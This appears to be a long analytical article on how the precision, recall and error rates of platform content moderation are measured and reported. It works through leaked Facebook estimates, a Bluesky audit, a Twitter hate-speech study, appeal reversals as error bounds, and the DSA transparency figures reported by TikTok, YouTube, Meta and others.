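A platform can raise its proactive rate by removing fewer posts. Suppose that 100 of the 2,120 removals in the million-post example began with user reports, and that 95 of those were correct. The proactive rate is 95.3%. If the platform then drops its report button and those 100 posts stay up, the proactive rate rises to 100% and recall falls from 63.5% to 60.3%. Something similar may have happened at Facebook. In 2019 the company cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced complaints, according to a Wall Street Journal report on internal documents, carried by Fox Business in *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*. The report said these changes made the company's AI look more successful than it was.

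The other substitute is view-based prevalence. Rosen called it the most important measure and put it at about 0.05% of views for hate speech, down by almost half in three quarters. Unlike recall over removals, it reflects demotion. But a low figure can result from well-behaved users as well as from good moderation, so it is compatible with almost any recall. To convert prevalence into recall, a platform would have to guess how many views its removed posts would have received had they stayed up.

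Facebook staff estimated something closer to recall, and their estimates became public in 2021 through documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had taken from the company. In mid-2019, according to Fox Business, a senior engineer estimated that the posts removed by automated systems accounted for just 2% of views of hate speech that broke the rules. He thought it would be very difficult to get beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3% to 5%, and at 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. CBS News reported a researcher's estimate that Facebook caught less than 1% of hate speech in Afghanistan.

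The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) contrasted these estimates with Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found. If the 94% was the proactive rate, the testimony and the estimates could both be true. If a platform removed 50 of 1,000 hateful posts, 47 of them before any user reported them, its proactive rate would be 94% and its recall 5%.

The leaked estimates are hard to interpret because accounts of them differ on what they counted. Fox Business describes a share of views, but Shacknews' *Facebook only moderates 3-5% of hateful content* quotes a sentence saying that Facebook "may action as little as 3-5% of hate", with no mention of views. A post that software deletes before anyone sees it generates no views. If Facebook counted actual views, its fastest removals contributed nothing to the estimate, and recall by number of posts could have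 been much higher. The news reports also don't explain how staff sampled or labelled the content. Rosen objected that a focus on removals ignored demotion and other measures, but he gave no recall figure in his reply. The estimates still show that Facebook's staff believed its systems missed most hate speech while its public proactive rate was above 90%.

### The Bluesky audit

Outsiders can measure recall on Bluesky because the platform publishes both its stream of posts and the labels its moderation service applies. Most of these labels do not remove a post. Depending on the label and the user's settings, the app hides the post, adds a warning or only shows the label. Precision and recall here therefore describe labelling rather than removal.

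*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 posts that the service had labelled in 2025 and another 1,000 at random from the whole stream. Two of the researchers judged whether each post was harmful under Bluesky's policies, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 91% of posts, with a kappa of 0.80.

They judged 83.7% of the labelled posts harmful, a precision of 0.837. This figure gives equal weight to nine types of label, because the sample contained 111 or 112 posts of each, but the service applied the porn label more than 600 times as often as the threat label.

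| Label | Mainly applied by | Posts labelled in 2025 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | Software | 7,360,828 | 100% |
| Sexual | Software | 2,243,593 | 85.6% |
| Nudity | Software | 271,246 | 93.7% |
| Rude | People | 219,712 | 50.9% |
| Sexual-figurative | People | 134,942 | 95.5% |
| Graphic media | Software | 93,788 | 80.2% |
| Intolerant | People | 38,021 | 66.7% |
| Threat | People | 11,640 | 89.2% |
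| Self-harm | Software | 10,187 | 91.9% |

Weighting each label's precision by its volume raises the overall figure to about 95% and widens the gap between automated and manual labels. Precision for the automated labels rises from 90.3% to 96.4%, while for the manual ones it falls from 75.5% to 68.4%, because more than half of the manual labels are for rudeness. The audit may have overstated the errors in manual labels, because 97% of the posts labelled rude in the sample were replies, and the researchers judged them without seeing the conversation. They also counted a label as correct whenever the post was harmful in some way, even if a different label would have fitted better.

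Recall was much lower. The researchers found 27 harmful posts in the random sample, and the service had labelled only 6 of them, a recall of 0.222. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.11 to 0.41, because there were so few harmful posts. Ten of the 27 were of kinds that software labels, and it had caught 6 of those, a recall of 0.6 (interval 0.31 to 0.83). The other 17 were of kinds that people label, and the service had caught none, which is consistent with a true recall of up to about 0.18. Singh and colleagues explain that moderators usually see only posts that someone has reported or that the system has surfaced.

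The audit's other figures allow a somewhat firmer estimate of recall. Singh and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts between March and December 2025, and the service had labelled 11.9 million of them, or 1.04%. If 95% of those labels were right, correctly labelled posts made up about 0.99% of the total. The random sample suggests that unlabelled harmful posts made up another 2.1%. Recall is then 0.99 / (0.99 + 2.1), or about 32%, with a range of roughly 24% to 43%. The original estimate was lower partly because the random sample happened to include only 6 labelled posts, when about 10 would be typical.

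Recall also depends on how long after posting the audit takes place. The median porn label appeared 5.5 seconds after the post, but the median rude label took 8.4 days. Only a quarter of rude labels appeared within 1.4 days, so an audit one day after posting would have counted more than three quarters of them as misses.

To find out why the software missed harmful images, Singh and colleagues searched 40 million posts for the unlabelled post most similar to each of 336 labelled images. They ran both sets of images through a reconstruction of Bluesky's system. A commercial service, Hive AI, scores each image on 128 visual classes, such as visible blood, and Bluesky's rule engine, Automod, applies fixed thresholds to 16 of those scores. The reconstruction used published rules from 2024, which may have changed since. It flagged 311 of the labelled images and 47 of the unlabelled ones. The researchers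 checked the remaining 289 unlabelled images and judged 36 of them harmful.

In 22 of the 36 cases, a score that Automod uses was at least 0.55 but below the threshold, which can be as high as 0.98. A lower threshold would catch some of these, but others were far below it (the median gap for one sexual class was 0.28), and the study didn't measure how many more images would be wrongly labelled. In the other 14 cases, the image scored at least 0.80 on a class for which Automod has no rule, such as general suggestiveness. No change of threshold would catch these, and a platform that sampled images by Automod's 16 scores would seldom find them.

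Singh and colleagues describe the 36 harmful posts as 10.7% of the similar unlabelled posts and treat this as a lower bound on lost recall. But recall is the share of harmful posts that the service labelled, while the 10.7% is a share of similar posts, many of them harmless. The search shows how some harmful posts are missed but can't be used to estimate how many.

### Hateful tweets after five months

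Tonneau and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, starting with all 375 million public tweets from one 24-hour period, collected about ten minutes after posting. From these they drew 540,000 original tweets, including a random 30,000 in each of eight languages. The rest were sampled in proportion to early engagement, such as likes and replies, or came from four countries where English dominated. Three native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. In the random language samples, 706 of 240,000 tweets were hateful, which gives the 0.29% figure. Weighting the languages by their number of tweets lowers it to 0.23%.

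Five months later, in February 2023, 144 of the 706 hateful tweets (20.4%) were gone, and about 80% were still up. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 8.6% of the tweets. Another 11.8% had been deleted individually, and Twitter's data does not show whether the company or the author deleted them.

Hatefulness made little difference to whether a tweet disappeared. Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted a hateful tweet in the sample and 8.2% of the other users. In a statistical model, hateful tweets were 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than other tweets, with an interval from −0.4 to 5.6. The difference shrank to 0.2 points in a model that also accounted for scams, adult content and characteristics of the author. In that model, scams were 29 points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. So Twitter could act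 against some kinds of content, but there is little sign that it acted against hate speech. Hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in other languages, even though Germany had a law requiring platforms to remove illegal hate speech.

Hateful tweets that were more severe or had greater reach were no more likely to disappear either. Twelve of the 60 violent hateful tweets (20%) had disappeared, almost the same share as for the rest, but with so few violent tweets the study could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. Tweets that all three annotators had called hateful disappeared no more often than those that only one had. In the language samples weighted by engagement, the hateful tweets with the most engagement were slightly less likely to disappear, while the country samples showed no clear relationship between engagement and disappearance.

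These results put Twitter's recall for hateful tweets that were still up after ten minutes between 8.6%, if users made all the individual deletions, and 20.4%, if Twitter made them all. But a platform that deleted a fifth of all tweets at random would also have a recall of 20% for hate speech. The comparison with other tweets is therefore essential, and it suggests that when Twitter removed hateful tweets, or their authors' accounts, it did so mostly for reasons unrelated to hate.

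The data don't include tweets removed in the first ten minutes. If filters had deleted one hateful tweet in five before collection, recall could have been as high as 36% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.204). To check, Tonneau and colleagues searched all 375 million tweets for nine explicit phrases, such as calls to kill all members of a group. They found 90 matches, five of which were real calls for violence. Twitter therefore missed some of even the most obvious cases, but the search can't show how many it caught.

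The results cover tweets from a single day. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, during the study's five months, but Tonneau and colleagues attribute the results mainly to the team in place before the sale, which stayed for about a month after the tweets appeared. They cite one earlier estimate, for English tweets in 2020, that only 3.6% of hateful tweets were gone after a month.

Checking whether tweets are gone after five months also doesn't measure how well Twitter protected its users. A tweet removed in the fourth month counts as caught, although most of the people who would ever see it had probably already seen it. A tweet that stayed up counts as missed, even if Twitter demoted it so that hardly anyone saw it. Tonneau and colleagues couldn't observe demotion directly, but they found that violent hateful tweets attracted no less early engagement than comparable ones. When they simulated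 larger review teams, they measured success by how much engagement with hateful tweets early removal would prevent.

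## Checking an error rate against appeals

Relabelling thousands of posts is expensive, and outsiders can rarely do it. Appeals are a cheaper source of evidence because platforms already record them. Under the DSA, EU users have appealed 165 million decisions, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

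The share of appeals that succeed differs from the error rate of removals because its denominator is complaints, not removals. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. Maynard calls this share the closest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate".

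### Who appeals

TikTok's figures for the EU show how far apart the two can be. In those six months it decided 15.4 million complaints and reversed 46.2% of them, or about 7.1 million. Over the same period it took 258.69 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, according to Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. That is roughly one complaint for every 17 actions, and the reversals amount to only 2.8% of the actions. (These ratios are approximate, because users can also complain about other decisions, such as a refusal to remove a post they reported.)

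Neither percentage is TikTok's error rate. The 2.8% leaves out every mistake that nobody appealed, and the 46.2% depends on who chose to appeal. Suppose that in the million-post example, users appeal 60 of the 215 wrongful removals and 40 correct ones, and the platform decides every appeal correctly. The success rate of appeals is then 60%. If a longer form discourages 30 of the 40 appeals against correct removals, the rate rises to 86%. If a one-click button instead attracts 200 more such appeals, it falls to 20%, even though the number of wrongful removals is still 215.

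*AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on r/pics, a Reddit community with over 29 million members, in which requiring a form changed which appeals reached moderators. During four months in 2022, 880 users appealed against bans. The volunteer moderators saw all 438 appeals from a randomly chosen control group. The other 442 users first had to fill in a form about their behaviour and the community's rules, and only 131 did so. Among users whose first message was toxic, 8.7% completed the form, compared with 32.7% of the rest.

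Moderators granted 90 appeals, about half in each group. If the split was even, they granted about 10% of the appeals they saw in the control group and 34% in the other. Because the assignment was random, the bans in the two groups should have been about equally justified.

### What reversals can prove

Reversals can still show that a platform made at least a certain number of mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues develop this argument in their theoretical paper, which reports no data. Let D be the number of removals in a defined set, R the number of those that the platform reversed, and F the unknown number that were wrong. Each reversal identifies one removal in the set that the platform itself has admitted was wrong. The reversed removals are therefore a subset of the wrongful ones, so

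F ≥ R, and precision = (D − F) / D ≤ 1 − R / D

The bound holds no matter who appeals. If only professional photographers appealed, R would omit most mistakes, but the ones it included would still be mistakes. The bound also holds before all the appeals have arrived, because later reversals can only raise the count.

The argument does depend on how the platform decides and counts reversals:

- Every counted reversal must belong to a removal in the set.
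- No removal may count twice.
- The second review must use the same evidence, policy and standard of proof as the first.
- The reversal must be a real admission that the removal broke the platform's own policy.

Some reversals will fail the last two conditions. A platform may restore a post out of goodwill, or because its author supplied new context. On r/pics, moderators considered whether a banned user had reflected on their behaviour, so a granted appeal could mean forgiveness. Agarwal and colleagues allow for this with ε, the share of counted reversals that were not real admissions of error:

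F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

They illustrate the check with a platform that removes 1,000,000 posts and has an error budget of 3%, meaning that it has promised to make no more than 30,000 wrongful removals. It reverses 47,000 removals on appeal, or 4.7%. If all of those reversals were admissions of error, the platform has missed its target. To claim that it met the target, the platform would have to argue that at least 17,000 of the reversals (36.2%) were not admissions of error. It could also have discovered the problem early, when reversals reached 30,000, or 64% of the eventual total. If the total had been going to reach 150,000, the platform could have discovered the problem after 20% of the reversals.

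The platform must have set the budget before it saw the results, and the budget must apply to this set of removals. If 3% is a long-run goal, the reversals show only that this set exceeded it. The DSA doesn't require platforms to declare a target in advance, so outsiders often have nothing to compare the reversals with. They can still use R / D as a minimum error rate.

Counting reversals by the quarter in which they occur can produce a false finding. Suppose a platform removes 2 million posts in one quarter and 1 million in the next, and eventually reverses 2.5% of each quarter's removals, half in the same quarter and half in the next. Its second-quarter records will show 25,000 reversals of first-quarter removals and 12,500 reversals of second-quarter removals. The total is 3.75% of second-quarter removals, so the platform appears to exceed a 3% error budget that it met in both quarters.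 Each reversal must be counted in the quarter when the post was removed.

A platform can have few reversals and still make many errors. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals will stay within a 3% budget even if every removal was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues would classify such a result as uninformative and have platforms publish the share of removals that users could appeal.

### A ceiling on recall

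User reports support a similar argument about misses. When a platform leaves a post up and later removes it after a report, on the same evidence and under the same policy, it has admitted a miss. Let C be the number of such posts, δ the share that were not real misses, and T the number of correct removals. Then

recall ≤ T / (T + (1 − δ) × C)

The platform doesn't know the exact number of correct removals, T, but T can't exceed the total number of removals, D, so the platform can use D to calculate an upper limit on recall. In the example by Agarwal and colleagues, 1,000,000 removals and 140,000 confirmed misses give a limit of 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%, if δ is zero. Subtracting the 47,000 reversals from the removals lowers the limit to 87.2%. In both cases, recall can't reach a target of 95%.

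Calculating T from an audit's best estimate of precision can put the ceiling on recall below the true recall. Suppose a platform makes 100 removals, all correct, and has 5 misses, all confirmed. Its true recall is 100 / 105, or 95.2%. If a sample happens to put precision at 95%, T becomes 95 and the ceiling becomes 95 / (95 + 5), or 95%.

The ceiling is valid only if D counts all violating posts that were removed without a report, whichever system removed them. If another team's software had removed 2 million more such posts in the example, the ceiling would be 95.5%, and the platform might have met its target. The calculation also counts a post removed after a report as a miss, so the ceiling applies to the recall of the platform's own detection, not to that of the whole pipeline, which includes removals after reports.

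When there are few user reports, the ceiling is far above the actual recall. In the version of the million-post example where 100 removals began with user reports, 95 of those removals were correct. The other 2,020 removals and these 95 confirmed misses give a ceiling of 95.5%, while the actual recall without user reports was 60.3%.

### Comparing reversals with an audit

A platform without a declared target might compare its reversals with its own audit. Agarwal and colleagues built this check first and concluded that it doesn't measure the quality of moderation. Suppose the platform audits 3,460 of a million removals and finds 3% wrong, with a 95% interval of 2.4% to 3.6%. The upper limit corresponds to 36,000 wrongful removals, so under this check 47,000 reversals would seem to prove that moderation was worse than the audit had found.

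F is at least as large as R, so if R exceeds the audit's upper limit, F must exceed it too, and the interval has missed the true value. With a sound audit, the true value lies above the upper limit of a 95% interval at most 2.5% of the time, however good or bad the moderation system is.

For example, suppose the true error rate rises from 3% to 15% while appeals continue to reverse a third of wrongful removals. Reversals increase from 10,000 to 50,000. But a new audit will also find that about 15% of removals are wrong, with an upper limit of around 162,000 wrongful removals. Reversals are still below that limit, so the comparison doesn't reveal the decline. Comparing them with a fixed budget of 30,000 wrongful removals would have revealed it.

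When reversals exceed the audit's limit, the platform should investigate the audit and its records. The sample may not represent the removals, or the labellers may have confirmed mistakes that the appeals staff recognised. Agarwal and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the two counts cover different decisions, for instance because a table of restored posts mixes successful appeals with bulk restorations of posts that a faulty classifier had removed. Chance can also produce an excess when a platform makes many such comparisons. With 20 independent categories, the probability of at least one false alarm could be as high as 40%.

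### TikTok's reinstated videos

TikTok removed 175,302,085 videos worldwide in the fourth quarter of 2025, 87% of them by automation, and reinstated 8,360,780 (4.8% of those removed) "after further review", according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. In a statement of 1 April, TikTok (2026) confirmed that it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed that quarter, and offered this as data on the accuracy of its moderation.

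The reinstatement count is more useful as a minimum number of mistakes. If every reinstatement corrected a mistaken removal from that quarter, at least 8.4 million removals were wrong and precision was at most 95.2%. Precision could have been far lower, because the count excludes wrongly removed videos that stayed down. If 25% of the reinstatements had other causes, the minimum would be 6.3 million, or 3.6% of removals.

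Outsiders can't check most of the assumptions behind that minimum. The phrase "after further review" doesn't specify whether a user appealed, whether the reviewer had new evidence, or whether TikTok restored a batch of videos after a software fault. It is also unclear whether a video that TikTok removed and restored twice counts once or twice. According to a note in TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2022), restored videos appear in both the removal total and the restoration total. The denominator therefore includes restored videos, at least in the older reports, but the note doesn't specify whether TikTok removed and restored them in the same quarter.

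Trujillo and colleagues record that TikTok also reported a precision of 97.6% for its automated moderation in the EU in the second half of 2025. The implied error rate of 2.4% does not necessarily conflict with the reinstatement of 4.8% of videos, because the two figures cover different regions, periods and types of content, and the 4.8% includes removals by people.

The EU complaints are a closer match, with reversals equal to 2.8% of actions, but they include partial reversals and complaints about human decisions. The total number of actions is also uncertain, because TikTok filed only 169.18 million of them in the Commission's public database. Using that total would raise the share to 4.2%. The gap between the reversals and the stated precision is a reason to ask TikTok for matching records, but it doesn't prove the precision figure is wrong.

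### Appeals Centre Europe

Companies decide their own internal appeals, but the DSA also lets users take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, reviews decisions by Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. According to its *Transparency Report*, it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 12,400 were eligible. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases in which it could review the content.

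| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content left up | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Content removed | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | Over 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% |

The largest category was content that platforms had left up after someone reported it as hate speech. The Centre reviewed 1,433 such cases and disagreed with the platform in 70% of them. The disagreement rate ranged from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok.

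These are not the platforms' error rates, because the disputes are far from a random sample. Three campaign groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases about content left up. The groups were looking for hate speech that platforms had missed, partly to build evidence for policy change. The Centre overturned the platform in 84% of the Slovak group's cases and 64% of the Polish group's. A different mix of groups would have changed the overall figure, even if moderation had stayed the same.

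Missing content adds a second kind of selection. If a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default, and it did so in 7,378 cases, or 72% of its decisions. Most of these cases concerned suspended accounts. For posts still online, the Centre can sometimes follow the user's link, but for removed posts it needs the platform to supply the content. It saw the content in only about a third of the nearly 1,800 removal disputes it decided. If it had seen the content in all of them, its overturn rate could have been from about 17% to 84%, depending on how the other cases turned out.

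If the defaults are counted as defeats, platforms lost 88% of the Centre's decisions. Defaults may also help explain why, in Maynard's tally, 85.5% of out-of-court decisions across all such bodies went against the platform in the second half of 2025. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may reach this stage or that platforms review their own decisions too generously. A platform that failed to send the content could produce the same result.

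The Centre applies the platforms' own policies, with reference to human rights, but its decisions are not binding, so a decision counts as an admission of error in Agarwal and colleagues' bounds only if the platform accepts it. The Centre knows of only a handful of the campaign groups' cases in which a platform accepted its decision. Its disagreements with platforms over removals still suggest that the platforms' own reversal counts leave out mistakes that an independent reviewer would recognise.

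### Fewer reversals without fewer mistakes

The simplest way for a platform to reduce its reversals is to refuse more appeals. If the platform with 47,000 reversals applied a stricter standard and granted only 28,000 appeals, its reversals would fall from 4.7% to 2.8% of removals, within the 3% budget. The other 19,000 posts would stay down. Agarwal and colleagues therefore argue that a fall in reversals needs an explanation before anyone counts it as an improvement. The DSA's wording also allows a platform to define its "accuracy" as the share of decisions it didn't overturn, in which case each refusal raises the published figure.

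A platform can also make appeals less likely to succeed. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's appeals process makes it difficult for EU users to explain why they disagree with a decision or to supply supporting evidence. Meta denies breaching the law. Excluding new evidence would make the remaining reversals fit the bound's assumptions better, but authors whose posts were harmless in context would be less likely to get them back.

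Discouraging or blocking appeals has a similar effect. In the second half of 2025, YouTube issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", by Maynard's count. These suspensions may keep junk out of the queue, but any justified appeals they prevent will be missing from the reversal count. On r/pics, moderators granted about as many appeals with the form as without it, which suggests that the form didn't deter justified appeals. But each group had only about 45 granted appeals, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop of a quarter.

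So that such changes aren't mistaken for progress, Agarwal and colleagues want someone outside the platform to set in advance the standard for granting appeals and the rules for counting them. Independent reviewers could also judge a random sample of rejected appeals without knowing the outcome. If the platform had begun to refuse appeals it would once have granted, some of the 19,000 posts in the example would start to appear in that sample.

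## Reading the error rates platforms publish

The draft DSA templates that Wei and colleagues criticised would have required platforms to report an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". The final templates, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), require the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation. Very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, first had to use these templates in their reports for July to December 2025, which were due by the end of February 2026.

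### What the template requires

Each platform fills in a spreadsheet, with separate rows for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier, and a breakdown by the EU's 24 official languages. It must justify its choice of indicators in a column for context. It must also describe the inputs behind the figures and the method of calculation in a free-text field of up to 5,000 characters. Reporting the accuracy of its human reviewers is optional.

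The regulation names the three measures without defining them. It calls for them "for automatically removed content", which makes no sense for recall if taken literally, because a set of only removed posts contains no violations that stayed up. Recall is then always 100%, and accuracy is the same as precision. To get any other result, a platform has to add posts that its software did not remove, and it can choose which ones. The regulation also does not set a standard for reference labels or require a minimum sample size or a confidence interval.

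The breakdown by language has a gap of its own. Under the regulation, an image that breaks the rules without any words counts towards no language, so the language figures can omit much of the nudity that software removes. Compliance was also patchy. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages and X only seven, while TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country instead. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content. Pinterest gave no breakdown at all. (The paper contradicts itself on LinkedIn, which it describes in one place as covering 22 languages and in another as reporting by country.)

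### The figures for late 2025

Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall values that eight platforms reported. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three, as explained below.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the tested set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
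| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 95–98% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | 59% |

At first sight X has the best software and Facebook, apart from YouTube's strange 0.0015, the worst recall. But the platforms did not test their software on comparable material. If a platform's accuracy (A), precision (P) and recall (R) all describe one set of posts, they determine v, the share of that set that broke the rules. Misses make up (1 − R) × v of the set, and wrongful removals make up R × v × (1 − P) / P. Together they account for all the errors, 1 − A, so

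v = (1 − A) / (1 − R + R × (1 − P) / P)

For TikTok this gives 0.082 / (0.062 + 0.023), or about 96%. The ranges in the table allow for rounding.

A high precision is easy to reach when nearly everything in the set breaks the rules. A program that removed every item in TikTok's set would have had a precision of about 96%, and TikTok reported 97.6%. The same program would have scored about 75% on X's set and 1% or less on Facebook's. X's 99.8% therefore required some ability to tell violations from permitted posts, and Facebook's 96% was the hardest of the three results to achieve. Facebook's recall of 0.52 may look poor mainly because its set resembles what people actually post. Its accuracy was 1.00 even though its software missed nearly half the violations.

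Snapchat's reported recall of 95%, precision of 94% and accuracy of 84% can't all describe the same set of posts. With that recall, misses make up at most 5% of the posts tested, and with that precision, wrongful removals make up at most 6%. Errors should therefore affect no more than 11% of posts, but an accuracy of 84% means they affect 16%. Snapchat may have measured the three figures on different posts, or averaged them over several classifiers. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software validate the reports against formal rules before publication, and a rule based on this arithmetic would have rejected Snapchat's entry.

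### TikTok's recall of 0.938

Social Media Today reported that TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review in the second half of 2025. It also reported a total of about 112 million removals. The percentage is the same as the recall in the table. The reported figure could mean either that TikTok's software caught 93.8% of all violations on the platform or that the software carried out 93.8% of TikTok's removals.

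The first reading is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figure. TikTok removed about 0.7% of the videos uploaded worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. If violations were about that rare in the tested set, a precision of 97.6% and a recall of 93.8% would give an accuracy above 99.9%, but TikTok reported 91.8%.

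The second reading fits much better. Take 10,000 removals, 9,380 by software and 620 by people, and suppose that 97.6% of each group were correct. Now treat the software as a classifier and count its errors within this set:

| | Broke the rules | Broke no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by software | 9,155 | 225 |
| Removed by people | 605 | 15 |

The software's precision is 9,155 / 9,380, or 97.6%. Its recall is 9,155 / 9,760, or 93.8%. Its accuracy is (9,155 + 15) / 10,000, or 91.7%, and rounding in the inputs is enough to explain the remaining difference of a tenth of a point. All three of TikTok's figures are what we would expect if the set contained only content TikTok had removed.

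This evidence is strong but circumstantial, since some other set with about 96% violations could produce the same numbers. Readers can look for the answer in the method description that TikTok must provide under the template. They can also check TikTok's recall for the first half of 2026. Social Media Today reported that August that TikTok had removed around 104 million items in that period, 94.1% of them automatically. If the recall is also 0.941, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

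On this reading, the figure doesn't measure violations that TikTok left up. If another violating item had stayed on the platform for every one TikTok removed, the software would have caught only 47% of violations, but the published recall would still be 0.938. If TikTok's reviewers had removed half as many items, with the software unchanged, the figure would have risen from 93.8% to 96.8%. TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its August 2026 update, so a rising automated share might reflect better software, less human review or both.

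### YouTube's recall of 0.0015

YouTube's figures for user content suggest that it made the opposite choice of denominator. In every million items of the set these figures imply, about 10,800 broke the rules. The software removed about 19 items, of which 16 were violations. Its accuracy would have been the same, to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point, if it had removed nothing.

The reported figures can hardly describe all of YouTube's automated moderation. Trujillo and colleagues count about 30 million actions that YouTube took on its own initiative against user content in those six months. If software alone took 10 million of them, 8.6 million would have been correct at the reported precision. If those were 0.15% of all violations, EU users would have encountered 5.8 billion violating items in half a year. The full set of items, violating or not, would exceed 500 billion, or more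 than 1,100 for each of YouTube's 479 million monthly users in the EU. Those numbers are implausible as counts of videos and comments, though not as counts of views.

So the numerator and the denominator probably cover different things. YouTube might have counted views, or compared one narrow system's removals with every violation on the site, including those that other systems or people caught. A mistake in the spreadsheet is also possible. The figures alone don't show which explanation is right, and the template has a context column for such cases. A similar value in YouTube's file for the first half of 2026 would make a mistake less likely and an unusual definition more likely. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists August 2026 reports from YouTube, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat and X.

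The figures for ads imply a test set that was 59% violations, which suggests that YouTube tested its software on ads it already had reason to suspect. The recall of 0.9996 therefore doesn't show that the software is hundreds of times better at judging ads, since it may leave out every violating ad that YouTube had no reason to suspect.

### From 99.2% to 97.6%

TikTok reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, the last period before the template. Half a year later, it reported that 97.6% of automated decisions had proved correct. If the two figures are treated as a single series, the error rate tripled from 0.8% to 2.4%.

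The two figures, 99.2% and 97.6%, may not measure the same thing, because TikTok has changed its method before. In its first DSA report, TikTok (2023) measured its automated moderation by the outcomes of users' appeals, so the result depended on who appealed. TikTok noted that its next report, for the last three months of 2023, covered a broader range of automated actions. By the second half of 2024, it was publishing an "accuracy rate" of 99.1% for its automated technologies (TikTok, 2025). TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) attributes the 99.2% to "our moderation systems" and doesn't explain whether appeals were still used to judge accuracy. For the 97.6%, Global Dating Insights mentions "subsequent checks" but doesn't identify who made them or how they chose the items.

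The scope probably changed as well. Removals rose from about 27.8 million to about 112 million between the two periods, while TikTok's monthly EU users increased by only 8 million, to 178 million, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. A fourfold rise in half a year suggests that the later total includes kinds of content that the earlier one left out, although TikTok may simply have removed more. If the scope did change, the added items could account for the whole decline. If TikTok still removed 27.8 million items of the old kinds with an accuracy of 99.2%, an accuracy of 97.1% on the other 84 million would bring the average down to 97.6%. The software could even have improved on the old kinds. Determining whether the quality or the counting changed would require a figure for the old categories under the new method, or for the new categories under the old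 method.

### Which actions count

Meta's last report before the template shows how much an overall rate can differ from the rates for individual languages. The *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that Meta later undid, for the first half of 2025. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For ordinary Facebook content, it was higher than that in all 24 languages, ranging from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with German at 18.5% and English at 10.7%.

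Closed accounts are the most likely explanation. Meta's note on the overall rate refers to "entities", which may include accounts. In those six months, its software closed 105 million Facebook accounts in the EU but removed only 19 million pieces of ordinary content. Users regained relatively few of those accounts. If accounts count towards the total, they far outnumber posts, and someone whose post has just been removed learns little from the 4.1%.

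Spam also dominates among posts. It made up 56% of Facebook's automated removals of ordinary content, while violence and incitement made up 0.4%. People were involved in 89% of removals of threats, so most of those removals don't enter a figure for automated removals. The template's rows for individual classifiers could show such differences, which can't be seen in a single overall value.

Meta calls the overturn rate only "directionally approximate". It counted reversals only until the end of July, so a post removed in early January had almost seven months to be restored, while one removed in late June had about one month. For the next half-year, Meta switched to the template's measures and reported a precision of 0.96 for Facebook and 0.97 for Instagram. These are higher than its worldwide figures of just over 90% and 87% for the third quarter, but the worldwide figures also include decisions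 made by people.

### Does the law ask for the wrong numbers?

*The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that platforms have long preferred to publish counts, and that the law has largely followed them. Its author, Davy, is a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute who used to work on trust and safety data at the design company Canva. Davy separates operational metrics, which count what a platform did, such as removals and appeals, from evaluation metrics, such as precision, recall and prevalence, which also require a person to judge whether the decisions were right.

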